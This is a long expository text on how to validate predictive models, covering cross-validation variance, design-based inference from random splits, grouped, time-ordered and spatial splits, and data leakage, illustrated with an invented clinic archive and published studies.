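Cross-validation is poor at estimating the true error of the particular model an analyst is about to use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that in ordinary linear regression with normal errors of constant variance, the cross-validated score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the inputs. This is because the score depends only on the residuals, which are independent of the fitted coefficients, and the true error depends only on those coefficients.

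They restate the result using two data sets with the same inputs but separately drawn outcomes. If a model is fit to the first data set, the cross-validated score from the second estimates that model's error just as well as the score from the first. Both scores instead track the average risk of the method.

The gap between the model's risk and the average risk is often small. When the number of inputs is fixed, the gap shrinks faster than the noise in the score as the number of cases grows. It would therefore be small relative to the noise for a regression with a dozen inputs fitted to thousands of clinic records, but it can matter with hundreds of inputs and a hundred patients.

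The margin of error causes more trouble. The usual recipe divides the standard deviation of the n losses by √n, which assumes that the losses are independent. They are not, because each case also helps to train the models that predict the others. With K folds, the variance of the score is

a₁/n + [(n/K − 1)/n] a₂ + [(n − n/K)/n] a₃

where a₁ is the variance of a single loss, a₂ the covariance between two losses in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between losses in different folds. The usual recipe keeps only the first term.

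For 10,000 cases and five folds, the variance has a weight of 0.0001 and the covariances have weights of about 0.2 and 0.8, so even tiny covariances matter. If every pair of losses had a correlation of only 0.0001, the variance of the score would be about twice what it would be with uncorrelated losses.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased under all distributions. In an extreme case, something raises all the losses by the same amount. The spread among them stays the same, so an analyst with only one run can't detect the shift from that spread. In the conference version, Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) had already warned that naive estimators may grossly underestimate the variance.

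Bates and colleagues simulated data sets with 90 cases and 1,000 inputs, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. Their remedy, nested cross-validation, estimates the variability of the score from many subsamples. In many of their examples, the new intervals had roughly the right coverage.

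All these results assume independent draws from one distribution. For the archive, "the average over training samples" would be an average over archives that nobody collected.

### The split as a draw from an urn

Without a sampling model, we treat everything in the archive's records as fixed, including whether the patient returned. The only randomness is in the analyst's choice of which records to use for fitting and which for testing.

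The five invented patients waited 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10 days, and with so few we can list every possible split. This time the analyst takes the mean wait of two patients, uses it to predict the waits of the other three, and scores the predictions by squared error.

| Waits used for fitting | Number of such splits | Prediction | Average squared error on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 18.00 |
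| 2 and 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 14.25 |
| 2 and 10 | 1 | 6.0 | 3.00 |
| 4 and 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 13.67 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| 4 and 10 | 2 | 7.0 | 12.67 |
| 5 and 10 | 1 | 7.5 | 18.25 |

The average score over the ten splits is 13.5. If a random number generator picks one of the ten with equal probability, the expected score of that split is also 13.5. So the score from one random split is an unbiased estimate of the average over all splits of that size. This remains true if the analyst tests only one of the three remaining patients, as long as that patient is also drawn at random. It holds for any fitting method, any loss and any kind of patient.

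In *Combinatorial Theory of Overfitting*, Vorontsov calls the average over all splits "complete cross-validation". His theory makes one probabilistic assumption, that all divisions of the cases into training and test sets of given sizes are equally probable. He describes this assumption as "weak" in his 2011 slides, *Recent Advances on Generalization Bounds*. It is weaker than assuming i.i.d. draws, and it is true when a random number generator makes the split. There are too many ways of choosing 900 records from 10,000 to list them all, but shortcuts exist for simple rules. Ishkina (2018), in *Combinatorial Bounds of Overfitting for Threshold Classifiers*, gives an efficient algorithm for rules that compare one number with a cut-off.

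How close this comes to the standard theory is clear from Zhang and Lee (2023), in *Design-based individual prediction*. They predict the unseen members of a population by the mean of m sampled ones, and compare the expected squared error per case in two ways:

- under an i.i.d. model: (1 + 1/m)σ²
- under simple random sampling from a finite population: (1 + 1/m)S²

The first is Dawid's formula again. In the second, S² is the variance of the finite population, which is the sum of squared distances from the population mean divided by one less than the population size. For the five patients, S² is 36/4 = 9, and with m = 2 the formula gives 1.5 × 9 = 13.5, which matches the average in the table.

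An analyst who has only the sample would estimate σ² and S² by the same number, although S² could be calculated from the complete list and σ² describes a distribution that nobody has seen. Zhang and Lee point out that the model-based figure could be invalid if the unobserved cases differ from the observed ones. The design-based figure is valid because the researcher drew the sample at random, but like all design-based inference it covers only the listed population.

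### Thirty-six errors in 300 records

Suppose the clinics in the archive recorded returns only on paper. Somebody has to look up each one, and the research group can look up only 1,200. It draws 900 records at random and fits a model to them. It then draws 300 at random from the other 9,100 and finds that the model is wrong for 36 of them.

The estimated error rate among the 9,100 records is 36/300 = 12%, or about 1,092 wrong predictions. Once the model is fixed, each of the 9,100 records has a loss of 0 or 1, whether or not anyone looks it up. The 300 are tickets from an urn holding those 9,100 losses, so the variance of the score is

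(1 − n/N) S²/n

Here n is the 300 records tested, N is the 9,100 that the group could have tested, and S² is the variance of the losses. The group estimates S² from the test records as 0.12 × 0.88 × 300/299, or 0.106. The standard error is then

√[(1 − 300/9,100) × 0.106/300] ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points.

*Validation of Matching* (Le, Bax and colleagues, 2014) collects several methods for turning this into an interval when draws are made without replacement, for use in checking algorithms that match user profiles across social networks. One is Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for such draws as well as for i.i.d. ones. Another takes each possible number of errors among the 9,100 and calculates exactly how often a draw of 300 would contain as few or as many errors as were observed.

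| Method | 95% interval for the error rate among the 9,100 |
|---|---|
| Score ± 1.96 standard errors | 8.4% to 15.6% |
| Exact count of possible draws | 8.6% to 16.2% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 4.2% to 19.8% |

The exact count is the best choice here because it needs no approximation and a computer can do it in a moment. Hoeffding's interval is more than twice as wide as necessary.

None of the three intervals requires the patients to be independent. Patients of one clinic may resemble each other closely, which was a serious problem when the archive was used to represent all the patients of a region. That resemblance does not invalidate the intervals here, because the losses are fixed, including any cluster of 1s from hard patients in one clinic, and the 300 were drawn at random.

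If the group looked up all 9,100 records, n would equal N and the variance would be zero. The group could calculate this model's error rate on these records by counting, without any inference. It still wouldn't know exactly how well the method does on average over other choices of 900 training records.

Five-fold cross-validation of the full archive is similar. It tests every record once, so its score exactly describes the performance of five particular models. The only randomness is in how the records fell into folds. The group can estimate its effect by reshuffling the records, repeating the procedure and looking at the spread of the scores. That spread would not measure how much the score would change with other patients.

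The 12% error rate is for the model fitted to 900 records. The group will probably refit the model to all 1,200 before using it, which leaves no records for testing the new model. Le and colleagues get around this by counting how often the two models disagree, which doesn't require looking up any outcomes. The refitted model can be wrong where the first was right only if the two disagree. If they disagree on 182 of the 9,100 records, or 2%, the refitted model's error rate is at most two percentage points above the first model's, so the upper limit rises from 16.2% to 18.2%. The true figure is probably lower, since this limit assumes that every disagreement is a new mistake.

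Zhang and Lee avoid the problem in a different way, for numerical predictions with squared error. They split the sampled cases at random many times, fit a model on each split, and average the models' predictions. The squared error of the averaged prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. For example, if two models predict 4 and 6 days for a patient who waited 10, their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26. The averaged prediction is 5, with a squared error of 25, and the variance of the two predictions is 1. Subtracting the variance of the predictions from the held-out errors gives an unbiased estimate of the error of a predictor that uses every sampled case, although in practice the analyst approximates the average with a limited number of splits.

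The claim covers only the archive. The group now knows roughly how well a model fitted to 900 of the archive's records predicts the other 9,100, but it doesn't yet know how well such a model would predict records from a sixth clinic or from next year.

*GoCo* (Wang, Shao and Liu, 2026) applies the same reasoning to genetics. The researchers wanted to publish computer predictions of what genes do, while limiting the share of unsupported ones to 10% for the average gene. They repeatedly shuffled a fixed panel of genes, using 10% to build candidate rules for what to publish, 60% to choose a rule and 30% to evaluate it. Genes that work together tend to share evidence, so their errors can't be treated as independent. The guarantee still holds because each gene's loss is a constant once a candidate rule is fixed. In the stricter version of the test, the chosen rule broke the 10% limit in at most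 one of 100 shuffles for each of four data sets.

Wang and colleagues explain the scope of their result more explicitly than most papers that report held-out scores. They state that the guarantee covers the fixed panel and one snapshot of the reference database, "not new genes outside the panel", and that "unsupported" means absent from the database, not biologically false.

### A theorem that counts draws

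The 12% calculation works because the group fixed the model before drawing the 300 test records. The error on the 900 training records would probably be too low, because the group used those records to choose the model. Learning theorists deal with this by bounding the gap between training error and later error for every rule in a class at once. The usual proof assumes i.i.d. draws, but *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) adapts it to a finite population.

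Their theorem starts with l + k cases with yes-or-no outcomes. Someone draws l of them without replacement for training, leaving k. The analyst picks a rule from a class with *VC dimension* h, the largest number of cases that rules in the class can divide into yes and no in every possible way. For example, the rules "predict a return if the patient is older than c" have h = 1. A single patient can get either prediction, depending on c, but for two patients of different ages, no c gives "yes" for the younger and "no" for the older.

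Let v be a rule's error rate on the training cases, u′ its error rate on the k remaining cases, and u its error rate on all l + k. For any gap ε with k ≥ l > 2/ε, the proportion of draws in which some rule in the class has |u′ − v| > ε is less than

9 · (2l)ʰ/h! · exp(−ε²l/4)

The proportion in which some rule has |u − v| > ε is less than

9 · (2l)ʰ/h! · exp(−ε²l(1/2 + l/k)²)

The factor (2l)ʰ/h! accounts for having many rules to choose from. It grows with the training set, but the exponential eventually shrinks faster, so their product approaches zero.

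Both bounds use a *counting measure*, which is the number of draws with some property divided by the number of all possible draws. In the table of ten splits, one has a score of 3 and the other nine have scores above 12, so the measure of the splits with a score below 12 is 1/10, however the analyst picks a split. If a random number generator picks it, the chance of getting the misleadingly low score is also 1/10. If the analyst instead trains on the two patients who happened to come first, 1/10 is not the chance that this particular split is the misleading one. Höltgen and Williamson say that reading the measure as a probability adds the assumption that all draws are equally probable.

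The bounds are too loose to be useful for the archive. With 900 training records, rules with h = 1 and a gap of ten percentage points, the first bound is about 1,700, which is uninformative because a proportion can't exceed 1. With 5,000 records for training and 5,000 left over, it falls to 0.34. For most models in use, h is much larger and the bound is worse. The group learns far more from looking up 300 held-out records than from the theorem.

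Höltgen and Williamson argue against the idea that data about people come from a true probability distribution. They ask readers to imagine a credit applicant with high income and an excellent record. Among millions of people, only three share this exact profile, and two of them defaulted. If the true chance of default is the frequency in the population, it is two thirds, and one more such person would change it to a half or three quarters. A bank wants a rule that works well on average, not an estimate of that number. The theorem shows that learning from data can work without a true distribution, so the fact that learning works doesn't imply that one exists.

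This account of what a score measures is convincing, but we still need an assumption about the future even after giving up the distribution. To apply the theorem to next year's patients, the research group has to place them in the same urn as this year's and suppose that this year's records are a fairly typical draw from it, although nobody shuffled the two years together. Höltgen and Williamson accept that we need some reason to believe that unseen data are similar to the data we have, and in their own tests on American census data, accuracy fell with each later year.

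### Why a shuffle cannot reveal a shared fault

Stone described a cautious statistician who sets aside a random part of the data without looking at it and then "plays without inhibition on what is left", confident that the part set aside will give an unbiased judgement. This confidence is justified for the data that were shuffled, but the shuffle limits what the judgement can detect.

Each clinic supplied a fifth of the archive. A random draw of 900 training records will include about 180 from each clinic, and a random draw of 300 test records about 60, give or take seven. Ages, diagnoses and months of admission will also be roughly balanced between the two sets, as will characteristics that nobody recorded. The training and test records are alike because the split was random, not because of any fact about the patients.

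Suppose a clerk at one clinic enters planned check-ups as returns. The mistake affects roughly the same share of the training records as of the test records. The model learns that patients with a planned check-up at this clinic "return", and the test counts those predictions as correct. The 12% is still a sound estimate of how often the model disagrees with the archive, but not of how often it is wrong about patients. Looking up more records would not help, because they would contain the same mistake at about the same rate.

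The same is true of patients outside the archive. Imagine two regions in which the five clinics hold identical records. In the first region, the other clinics treat similar patients, and the model would predict equally well for them. In the second, the other clinics treat much older patients, and the model would fail. Any given random split produces the same score in both regions, because the score depends only on the records in the archive. The group therefore can't tell which region it is in from random splits, however many it averages. A grouped split that holds out a whole clinic at least makes the test records differ from the training records in one respect.

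According to Carnegie Mellon University's lecture notes, a mere summary of the data "asserts nothing about the rest of the world". A held-out score from a random split goes further than a summary because the random draw justifies a claim about records in the archive that nobody has looked up. The draw does not justify claims about anything outside the archive.

### Scoring forecasts in the order they come

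Dawid, who had put the sampling model back into Stone's method, later developed a way of judging forecasts that doesn't need one. He called it *prequential*, from "predictive" and "sequential". The forecaster predicts the first outcome, sees it, uses it to predict the second, and so on. Each forecast uses only what was known at the time, and the score is the accumulated loss. *Why Prediction?* quotes a 1992 passage that gives the view behind this method. Dawid thought it misguided to believe that nature obeys some theory, and held that theories "can only be distinguished by means of their predictions about observables".

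Suppose the five patients, in order of arrival, waited 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, and we forecast each patient's wait as the mean of the earlier waits. The first patient has no forecast.

| Actual wait | Forecast | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 3.75 | 6.25 |

The prequential score averages 2.7 days. If the same patients had come in the opposite order, it would be 3.6. The leave-one-out score is 2.5 in either case because it ignores the order. A prequential score therefore depends on the order of the patients, which a shuffle destroys. Here the waits are getting longer and every forecast is too low, which suggests that the mean of past waits is a poor guide to the next one.

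The group could also score the archive this way. They would sort the records by date, fit a model to the first few months, forecast the next month, add that month's outcomes to the data, and refit. Suppose the error rate rises steadily from 10% early in the year to 16% at the end. A random split would mix the months and give a single figure somewhere in between. The sequential scores would show the rise, which matters to anyone planning to use the model next year.

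The method gives an exact record of how the forecasts did on this sequence, even if the patients were not independent or the clinics changed their admission rules halfway through. As long as the group keeps to the order, no later outcome can influence an earlier forecast.

A held-out score does not guarantee that the next forecasts will do as well. Some forecasting methods have mathematical guarantees that hold for any sequence, even one chosen by an opponent, but Höltgen and Williamson note that these guarantee little. One kind concerns *calibration*, which means that among the patients given a 20% chance of returning, about 20% do return. A forecaster can achieve this by giving every patient the overall rate, which doesn't help decide whom to telephone. Another kind concerns *regret*, the difference between the forecaster's total loss and that of the best of certain alternatives. A forecaster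 with low regret does nearly as well as the best alternative, but may still forecast badly if all the alternatives do.

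## Choosing what to hold out

The 12% error rate from the clinic archive applies to records from the same five clinics and the same months as the training records. If the research group wants to use the model on other patients, whose records it doesn't have, it can choose a split in which the test records differ from the training records roughly as the new patients will differ from those in the archive.

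### Writing down the new case

Before splitting the data, the group should describe in one sentence the patient whose return it wants to predict. The description has to include at least whether the patient comes from a clinic already in the data or a new one, and whether the visit is in the same period or later. The held-out records should then differ from the training records in the same way that this patient differs from the patients already in the data.

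| Patient to be predicted | Test records | Training records |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinics, same months | A random selection | All the others |
| Same clinics, later | The last months at every clinic | The earlier months at every clinic |
| New clinic, same months | Everything from one clinic | Everything from the other four |
| New clinic, later | The last months at one clinic | The earlier months at the other four |

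The last row is the most realistic for many uses, but it leaves many records unused. If the group has looked up 1,200 outcomes spread evenly over a year and tests on the last three months, each model has 720 records for training and 60 for testing. The group can't use the other 420 in that round.

*cv*, a statistical software manual (Fox and Monette, 2026), describes cross-validation as an analogy to collecting new data. The analogy also determines what information the model may use. A prediction can include a clinic's own return rate if the patient comes from a known clinic, but not if the clinic is new, because nobody would have that rate.

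The number of records can be a misleading measure of how much evidence there is. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 600 short segments of brain recordings from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. If an analyst splits the segments at random many times, the average score will be very stable, but it will still measure performance on new segments from people already in the training data.

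### Geisser's advice and Stone's reply

Seymour Geisser suggested in the *Discussion of Professor Stone's Paper* (1974) leaving out several cases at once and choosing them to suit the type of prediction needed. Suppose an analyst uses the mixing rule to predict waiting times, with α again as the weight on the overall average rather than the clinic's own. To predict one future patient at every clinic, Geisser would leave out one patient from each clinic at a time. If only one clinic needs predictions, he would leave out only that clinic's patients.

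The choice changes the answer. Take four invented waits, 2 and 4 days at one clinic and 6 and 8 at another, with squared error as the loss. Leaving out one patient at a time gives α = 0.18. Leaving out one patient from each clinic gives α = 0.22, which moves the predictions a little further towards the overall average. Geisser's formula for the second scheme is

α = r / [(r − 1)F + 1]

where r is the number of patients per clinic and F is the usual ratio of the variation between clinics to the variation within them. Here r is 2 and F is 8. When F is 1 or less, α is 1, and the analyst ignores the differences between clinics.

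Stone replied that Geisser was "on the wrong track in leaving out more than one item at a time". He conjectured that any optimality theorems would require leaving out exactly one case, but he gave no argument for this. His rule is sensible when the next case will relate to the data as each existing case relates to the others. It fails badly when the next case comes from a new clinic, because leaving out one of the 1,200 records keeps about 239 from the same clinic in the training set, and the model never has to predict for an unfamiliar clinic. Geisser's examples didn't include leaving out a whole group, but his principle covers it, and it has held up better than Stone's conjecture.

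### Random splits and the sea floor

A random split tests whether the model can fill in missing outcomes among cases like those in the training set. It keeps the training set large and varied. The results are misleading when the held-out cases have close relatives in the training set but the cases the model will later have to predict do not.

Alafate, Freund and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental design for bathymetry editing*, encountered this problem in maps of the sea floor. Ships working for 17 organisations had taken more than 400 million depth measurements, and human editors had marked them as good or bad. The researchers trained a classifier to do the editors' job and scored it by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad measurement as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When they split individual measurements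 at random into training and test sets, the classifier scored 0.9975. When they tried it on a cruise that was not in the training data, its accuracy fell significantly.

This happened because editors tend to mark long runs of consecutive measurements as bad, so a test measurement usually had training measurements right beside it with the same label. The classifier could use the time of day, latitude and longitude to locate these runs without learning what a bad measurement looks like. Shuffling the data did not remove the problem, because each measurement kept its time and position.

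Alafate and colleagues then switched to a *grouped split*. They kept each cruise on one side of the split, or cut the longest cruises into segments of 100,000 measurements (about 2,500 kilometres of travel) and kept each segment on one side. The scores fell considerably but were a better guide to how the classifier would do later. Keeping cruises whole is the stricter test, because segments of the same long cruise can end up on opposite sides of the split.

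Even whole cruises were the wrong group to hold out for some purposes. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each organisation and tested it on the data of all the others. Some of these combinations scored 0.5 or less, because ships, crews, sea conditions and editing standards differed too much between organisations. In nine comparisons, a classifier trained only on an organisation's own data beat one trained on everything, by between 0.7% and 6.9%. Someone who wants to edit an eighteenth organisation's data should therefore hold out whole organisations, since a good score on unseen cruises from the original 17 would be weak evidence that the classifier will work on the new data.

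### When the split changes the winner

Grouped splits make the score noisier because the test set contains fewer independent units. Each model is also trained without some groups that the final model will be trained on. If the final model will be used only on groups already in the data, the score is too pessimistic.

The grouping matters much more in some cases than in others. Fox and Monette predicted the mathematics scores of 7,185 American students in 160 high schools from the students' socioeconomic background and the type of school. The mean squared error was 37.4 when they held out students at random and 39.2 when they held out whole schools. The difference was under 5% because most of the variation was between students at the same school.

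Keevers (2019), in *Cross-validation is insufficient for model validation*, points out another problem with data of this kind. A randomly held-out set of students will usually include some whose schools are in the training set and, if some schools are small, others whose schools are not. The score then averages over two different tasks, in proportions that depend on which students happen to be selected.

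The split can also affect which model looks best. Fox and Monette invented data for 20 patients with five visits each. A higher dose of a drug relieved each patient's symptoms, but doctors gave higher doses to sicker patients, so those on high doses had worse symptoms on average. One model used only the current dose and a separate starting level for each patient. When the patients differed greatly, this model predicted new patients' symptoms very badly, but did relatively much better at predicting symptoms at further visits by known patients.

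The model learned that higher doses mean milder symptoms. This is right for a known patient, whose own starting level accounts for how sick they are. A new patient has no starting level yet, and a high dose is mainly a sign of severe illness. Adding each patient's average dose to the model improved predictions for both known and new patients. An analyst who held out only single visits might not have seen much need for this change.

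### Splitting by date

A *time-ordered split* trains on earlier cases and tests on later ones, which suits a model that people will use to predict future cases. However, it leaves the most recent records out of training, and these are probably the most relevant. A single year of data also provides only a few test periods, which may all be unusual in the same way. If neighbouring cases are strongly related, analysts sometimes leave a gap between the training and test periods.

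The score is a guide to the future only if the change from the training period to the test period is typical of later changes. Keevers illustrates the danger with Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza activity in the United States from people's Google searches. It accurately reproduced the official figures in 2007, but between 2009 and 2012 it got the timing and intensity of outbreaks wrong. Nobody knows exactly why, but Google kept updating the search engine, and people's habits change. No split of the earlier data could have tested for changes that had not yet happened.

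### The dispute over maps

Ecologists often measure something at scattered places and use a model to predict it everywhere else. In a *spatially blocked split*, the analyst divides the map into regions and holds out one whole region. *Spatial cross-validation* repeats this for every region. This tests whether the model predicts well in places far from any measurement. Researchers have disagreed for several years about whether that is the right thing to test for a map.

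Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) argued for blocking in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They used inventories of 11.8 million trees in central African forests to calculate the mass of living trees (biomass) in about 60,000 squares, each a kilometre across. They then predicted biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. R² is the share of the variation in biomass that the predictions account for.

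| How they held out squares | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in ten folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| In 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| No model, predicting the training average | – | 82 |

They also tested the model on single squares after removing all training squares within a certain radius of each. With a radius of 50 kilometres R² was about 0.15, and beyond 100 kilometres it was almost zero. A model given only the coordinates of each square did about as well as the one given satellite and climate data. The model seems to have used the satellite and climate data mostly to locate each square, and then to have predicted roughly the biomass of the nearest training squares.

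Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They treat a map as a finite population of small squares, each with a fixed prediction error, and define the map's accuracy as the average over all the squares. They recommend estimating this average by taking measurements at randomly drawn squares. As with the 300 records drawn from the archive, the errors need not be independent. Some of the sampled squares will lie close to training squares, in about the same proportion as in the whole map.

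Wadoux and colleagues took a biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth to compare the methods. They picked 500 training squares, fitted a model, and compared each estimate of its error with the actual error over the whole map. They did this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the training squares. A separate random sample gave unbiased estimates for all three. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares were spread over the whole map, but it underestimated the error when they were clustered. The two spatial methods overestimated the error in all three settings. These methods tested predictions only at places far from the training data, and most places on a well-covered map are not far from it.

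Wadoux and colleagues are right that a random sample of the map is the best way to estimate its average accuracy, and nobody in the dispute seems to deny this. The map-making guidelines in *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026) also make random sampling the standard, while acknowledging that it is not always feasible. But the experiment by Wadoux and colleagues doesn't invalidate the finding about central Africa. Someone who wants to know whether satellite images reveal biomass, or who needs predictions for a large area without any inventories, learns more from the blocked splits. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) makes a similar distinction. Its simulations favour spatial cross-validation for judging predictive models, but it warns that this result may not apply to judging maps.

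Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, argue that most maps fall between the two extremes, with some areas well covered and others empty. They recommend choosing the folds so that test points are about as far from the nearest training point as the places where predictions are needed are from the nearest measurement. This produces a nearly random split when the data are evenly scattered and a nearly blocked one when they are clustered.

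They repeated the Amazon experiment with four patterns of training data, and this method gave reliable estimates in three. The fourth involved mapping a region with no training data, and every form of cross-validation, including theirs, was too optimistic there. In such cases, they advise limiting both the map and the accuracy figure to places whose conditions resemble the training data.

Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, reweight the held-out errors. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the average error is 10 for test points near a training point and 30 for distant ones. If 90% of the test points are near, the ordinary average is 12. If half of the map is distant, the near and distant errors should each get half of the weight, which raises the estimate to 20. The method can weight by climate or land use as well as distance. It can't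 help if there are no distant test points, because then there are no distant errors to reweight.

Correcting the estimated error can also lower it. When Brenning and Suesse mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, the ordinary methods could overestimate the error because the measuring stations were not typical of the country. A harder split therefore doesn't always give a more accurate estimate of the error.

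### Leaving out one clinic at a time

As in the dispute over maps, the right split for the archive depends on where the model will be used. If it will serve only the five clinics, the random split is appropriate and 12% is the relevant figure, at least for the same months. If the group hopes to offer the model to a sixth clinic, it should leave out one clinic at a time.

The group has looked up 1,200 outcomes, about 240 from each of five clinics. It fits a model to the records from four clinics, about 960 in all, and tests it on the fifth. The results below are invented.

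| Clinic left out | Error rate |
|---|---|
| A | 11% |
| B | 14% |
| C | 13% |
| D | 19% |
| E | 28% |
| Mean | 17% |

The mean is five points higher than the 12% from the random split, probably because the model learned things about each clinic that don't help elsewhere, such as how its clerks code a planned check-up. A shortage of training data doesn't explain the gap, because the random-split model had only 900 training records.

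Averaging also hides large differences between clinics. The model did about as well at clinics A, B and C as in the random split, but much worse at E. Its error at E is above the 20% that "always no" gets across the archive, although the fair comparison is with that rule's error at E. The group should find out what is different about E before doing any more statistics.

The random choice of records does not explain the difference between clinics. The 240 records from clinic E were drawn at random from the 2,000 it supplied, so the formula for sampling without replacement applies. It gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 33% for the model's error on all 2,000. For clinic A, the interval is about 7% to 15%.

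The same calculation can be done for the five clinics, whether or not the resulting interval is justified. Their error rates have a standard deviation of 6.82 points, so the standard error is 6.82/√5, or about 3.05. The usual multiplier for five values is 2.78, which gives an interval of 8.5% to 25.5% for the mean error across all clinics.

The interval has no basis, because the five clinics volunteered. Clinics that offer their data to researchers may have tidier records, more staff or more interest in the problem than clinics that don't, and adding more volunteer clinics would not fix this. The five error rates also aren't independent, since any two of the models share three of their four training clinics.

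Even if the five clinics had been drawn at random, the interval would describe the mean over many clinics, while staff at a sixth clinic would need a prediction for their own. Clinic E's result already lies outside the interval. The corresponding interval for one new clinic would run from below zero to 38%, which is too wide to be much use.

The group can report that in five trials at clinics unknown to the model, the error was between 11% and 28%. This range describes those clinics and those models, and the error at the next clinic could fall outside it. Even if the sixth clinic is exchangeable with the other five, it has a one in six chance of being the hardest to predict, so an error above 28% wouldn't be very surprising. Baygin and colleagues likewise warn that leaving out one centre at a time gives very high uncertainty when there are few centres. Repeating the procedure doesn't help,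 because there are only five clinics to leave out.

If the group knows something about the clinics it hopes to serve, it can borrow the idea of weighting. Suppose 60% of the patients in those clinics resemble the patients of clinic E, and the rest are divided equally among the other four types. The weighted error is then

0.1 × (11 + 14 + 13 + 19) + 0.6 × 28 = 22.5%

This is probably a better forecast than 17%, but it depends on the judgement that the new patients resemble those of clinic E in the ways that matter for the model's predictions. The held-out records can't confirm that judgement.

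### Testing on data from elsewhere

In *external validation*, the analyst tests a finished model on data from another place, time or source. Baygin and colleagues contrast it with internal validation, which only rearranges one data set. Leaving out clinic E is still internal validation, because the same research group cleaned all the records, settled on one definition of a return, and chose the variables after seeing data from all five clinics. A sixth clinic might count a visit to its emergency room as a return, or fail to record one of the variables.

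The group fits the model to all 1,200 records, then applies it unchanged to the new clinic's records. If the group looks up the outcomes for a random sample of 300 of the 2,000 new records and the error rate is near 20%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That margin applies only to the new clinic's records from that period. Success at one cooperative neighbouring clinic is weak evidence about the rest of the region. A failure there is informative mainly if the group can find the cause.

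To estimate the average error across all the region's clinics, the group could do what Wadoux and colleagues recommend for maps. It would get a list of every clinic, draw some at random, and persuade them to take part. The random draw would justify an interval for that average, provided that few of the chosen clinics refused. This takes much more work than running another five-fold cross-validation, which is presumably why people seldom do it.

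The model's predictions for a later period have to be tested separately. Keevers calls cross-validation an initial assessment and says that true validation comes from monitoring a system after its release. Monitoring this model would be fairly easy, since the clinic knows after 30 days whether a patient came back. Monitoring gets harder once the staff act on the predictions. If they call the patients the model rates most likely to return, and the calls work, fewer of those patients will return, and the model will appear to have been wrong about them.

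## Leaks and repeated testing that inflate the score

A held-out score can be wrong even about the archive's own records. The 12% error rate is sound only if the model had no more information about the 300 test records than it would have about a patient in real use. *Leakage* is information that the model has in testing but would not have in use, and it usually makes the score look too good. Choosing a model because it did well on the test records has the same effect, even if nothing leaked.

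### Preprocessing on all rows

Suppose some of the 1,200 records with known outcomes lack a blood pressure reading, and the research group fills each gap with the average of all the recorded readings. That average includes readings from test records, so the training data depend slightly on the test data. Rescaling a variable by its overall mean and spread creates the same dependence.

This leak is hard to see in the score, because a few hundred test readings barely move the average, but it is easy to find in the code, where the cleaning step comes before the split. Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023), in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, recommend calculating quantities like this average from the training records and applying them unchanged to the test records. They also warn against calculating a separate average for the test records. In use, the model may receive one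 patient's reading at a time, and a single reading minus its own average is always zero.

A cleaning step that uses the outcome is more dangerous. In *target encoding*, the analyst replaces each diagnosis code with the share of patients with that code who returned. If the analyst computes these shares from all the records, a code that occurs in only one record is replaced with 1 if that patient returned and 0 if not. When that record is in the test set, the model's input contains the outcome it is supposed to predict.

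### The same patient on both sides

If one patient's records fall on both sides of the split, the model can do well by recognising the patient. A rule that copies the outcome of the most similar training record will be right about every exact duplicate, even if it has learned nothing about illness. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the problem with constructed figures for their 600 brain recordings from 30 people. Accuracy is 97.0% when the analyst splits the recordings at random and 71.0% when all of each person's recordings stay on one side.

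Relatives in both the training and test sets can also inflate the score, though less than duplicate records do. Sasse and colleagues predicted psychological test scores from brain scans in a data set that includes twins and other siblings. The predictions were more accurate overall when siblings could be divided between the two sets. Some analysts also create duplicates. When few patients return, they copy the records of those who did, to balance the two groups. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same record end up in both sets.

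To check for this leak, the group can search for identical rows and patient identifiers that appear in both the training and test sets, then compare the score from the random split with the score from a split that keeps each patient's records together. It can prevent the leak by removing duplicates, splitting by patient (unless the model is meant for later visits by known patients), and copying records only within the training set.

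### Variables recorded after the outcome

A variable that gives away the outcome stays in the data however the records are split. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* by predicting in-hospital deaths across 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, using only the diagnostic codes that the hospital assigns for billing. Three kinds of model reached an AUROC between 0.971 and 0.976, better than published models that were also given much more of the patients' records.

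The hospital finalises these codes after discharge. The strongest predictors included "brain death", "cardiac arrest" and "encounter for palliative care", which a doctor could not have looked up on the day of admission. Ramadan and colleagues had split the admissions by date and kept patients from the training set out of the test set. This split did not prevent the leak, because the test records contained the same codes.

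The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 widely cited prediction studies that used this hospital's data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used the codes, even though the documentation warns against it.

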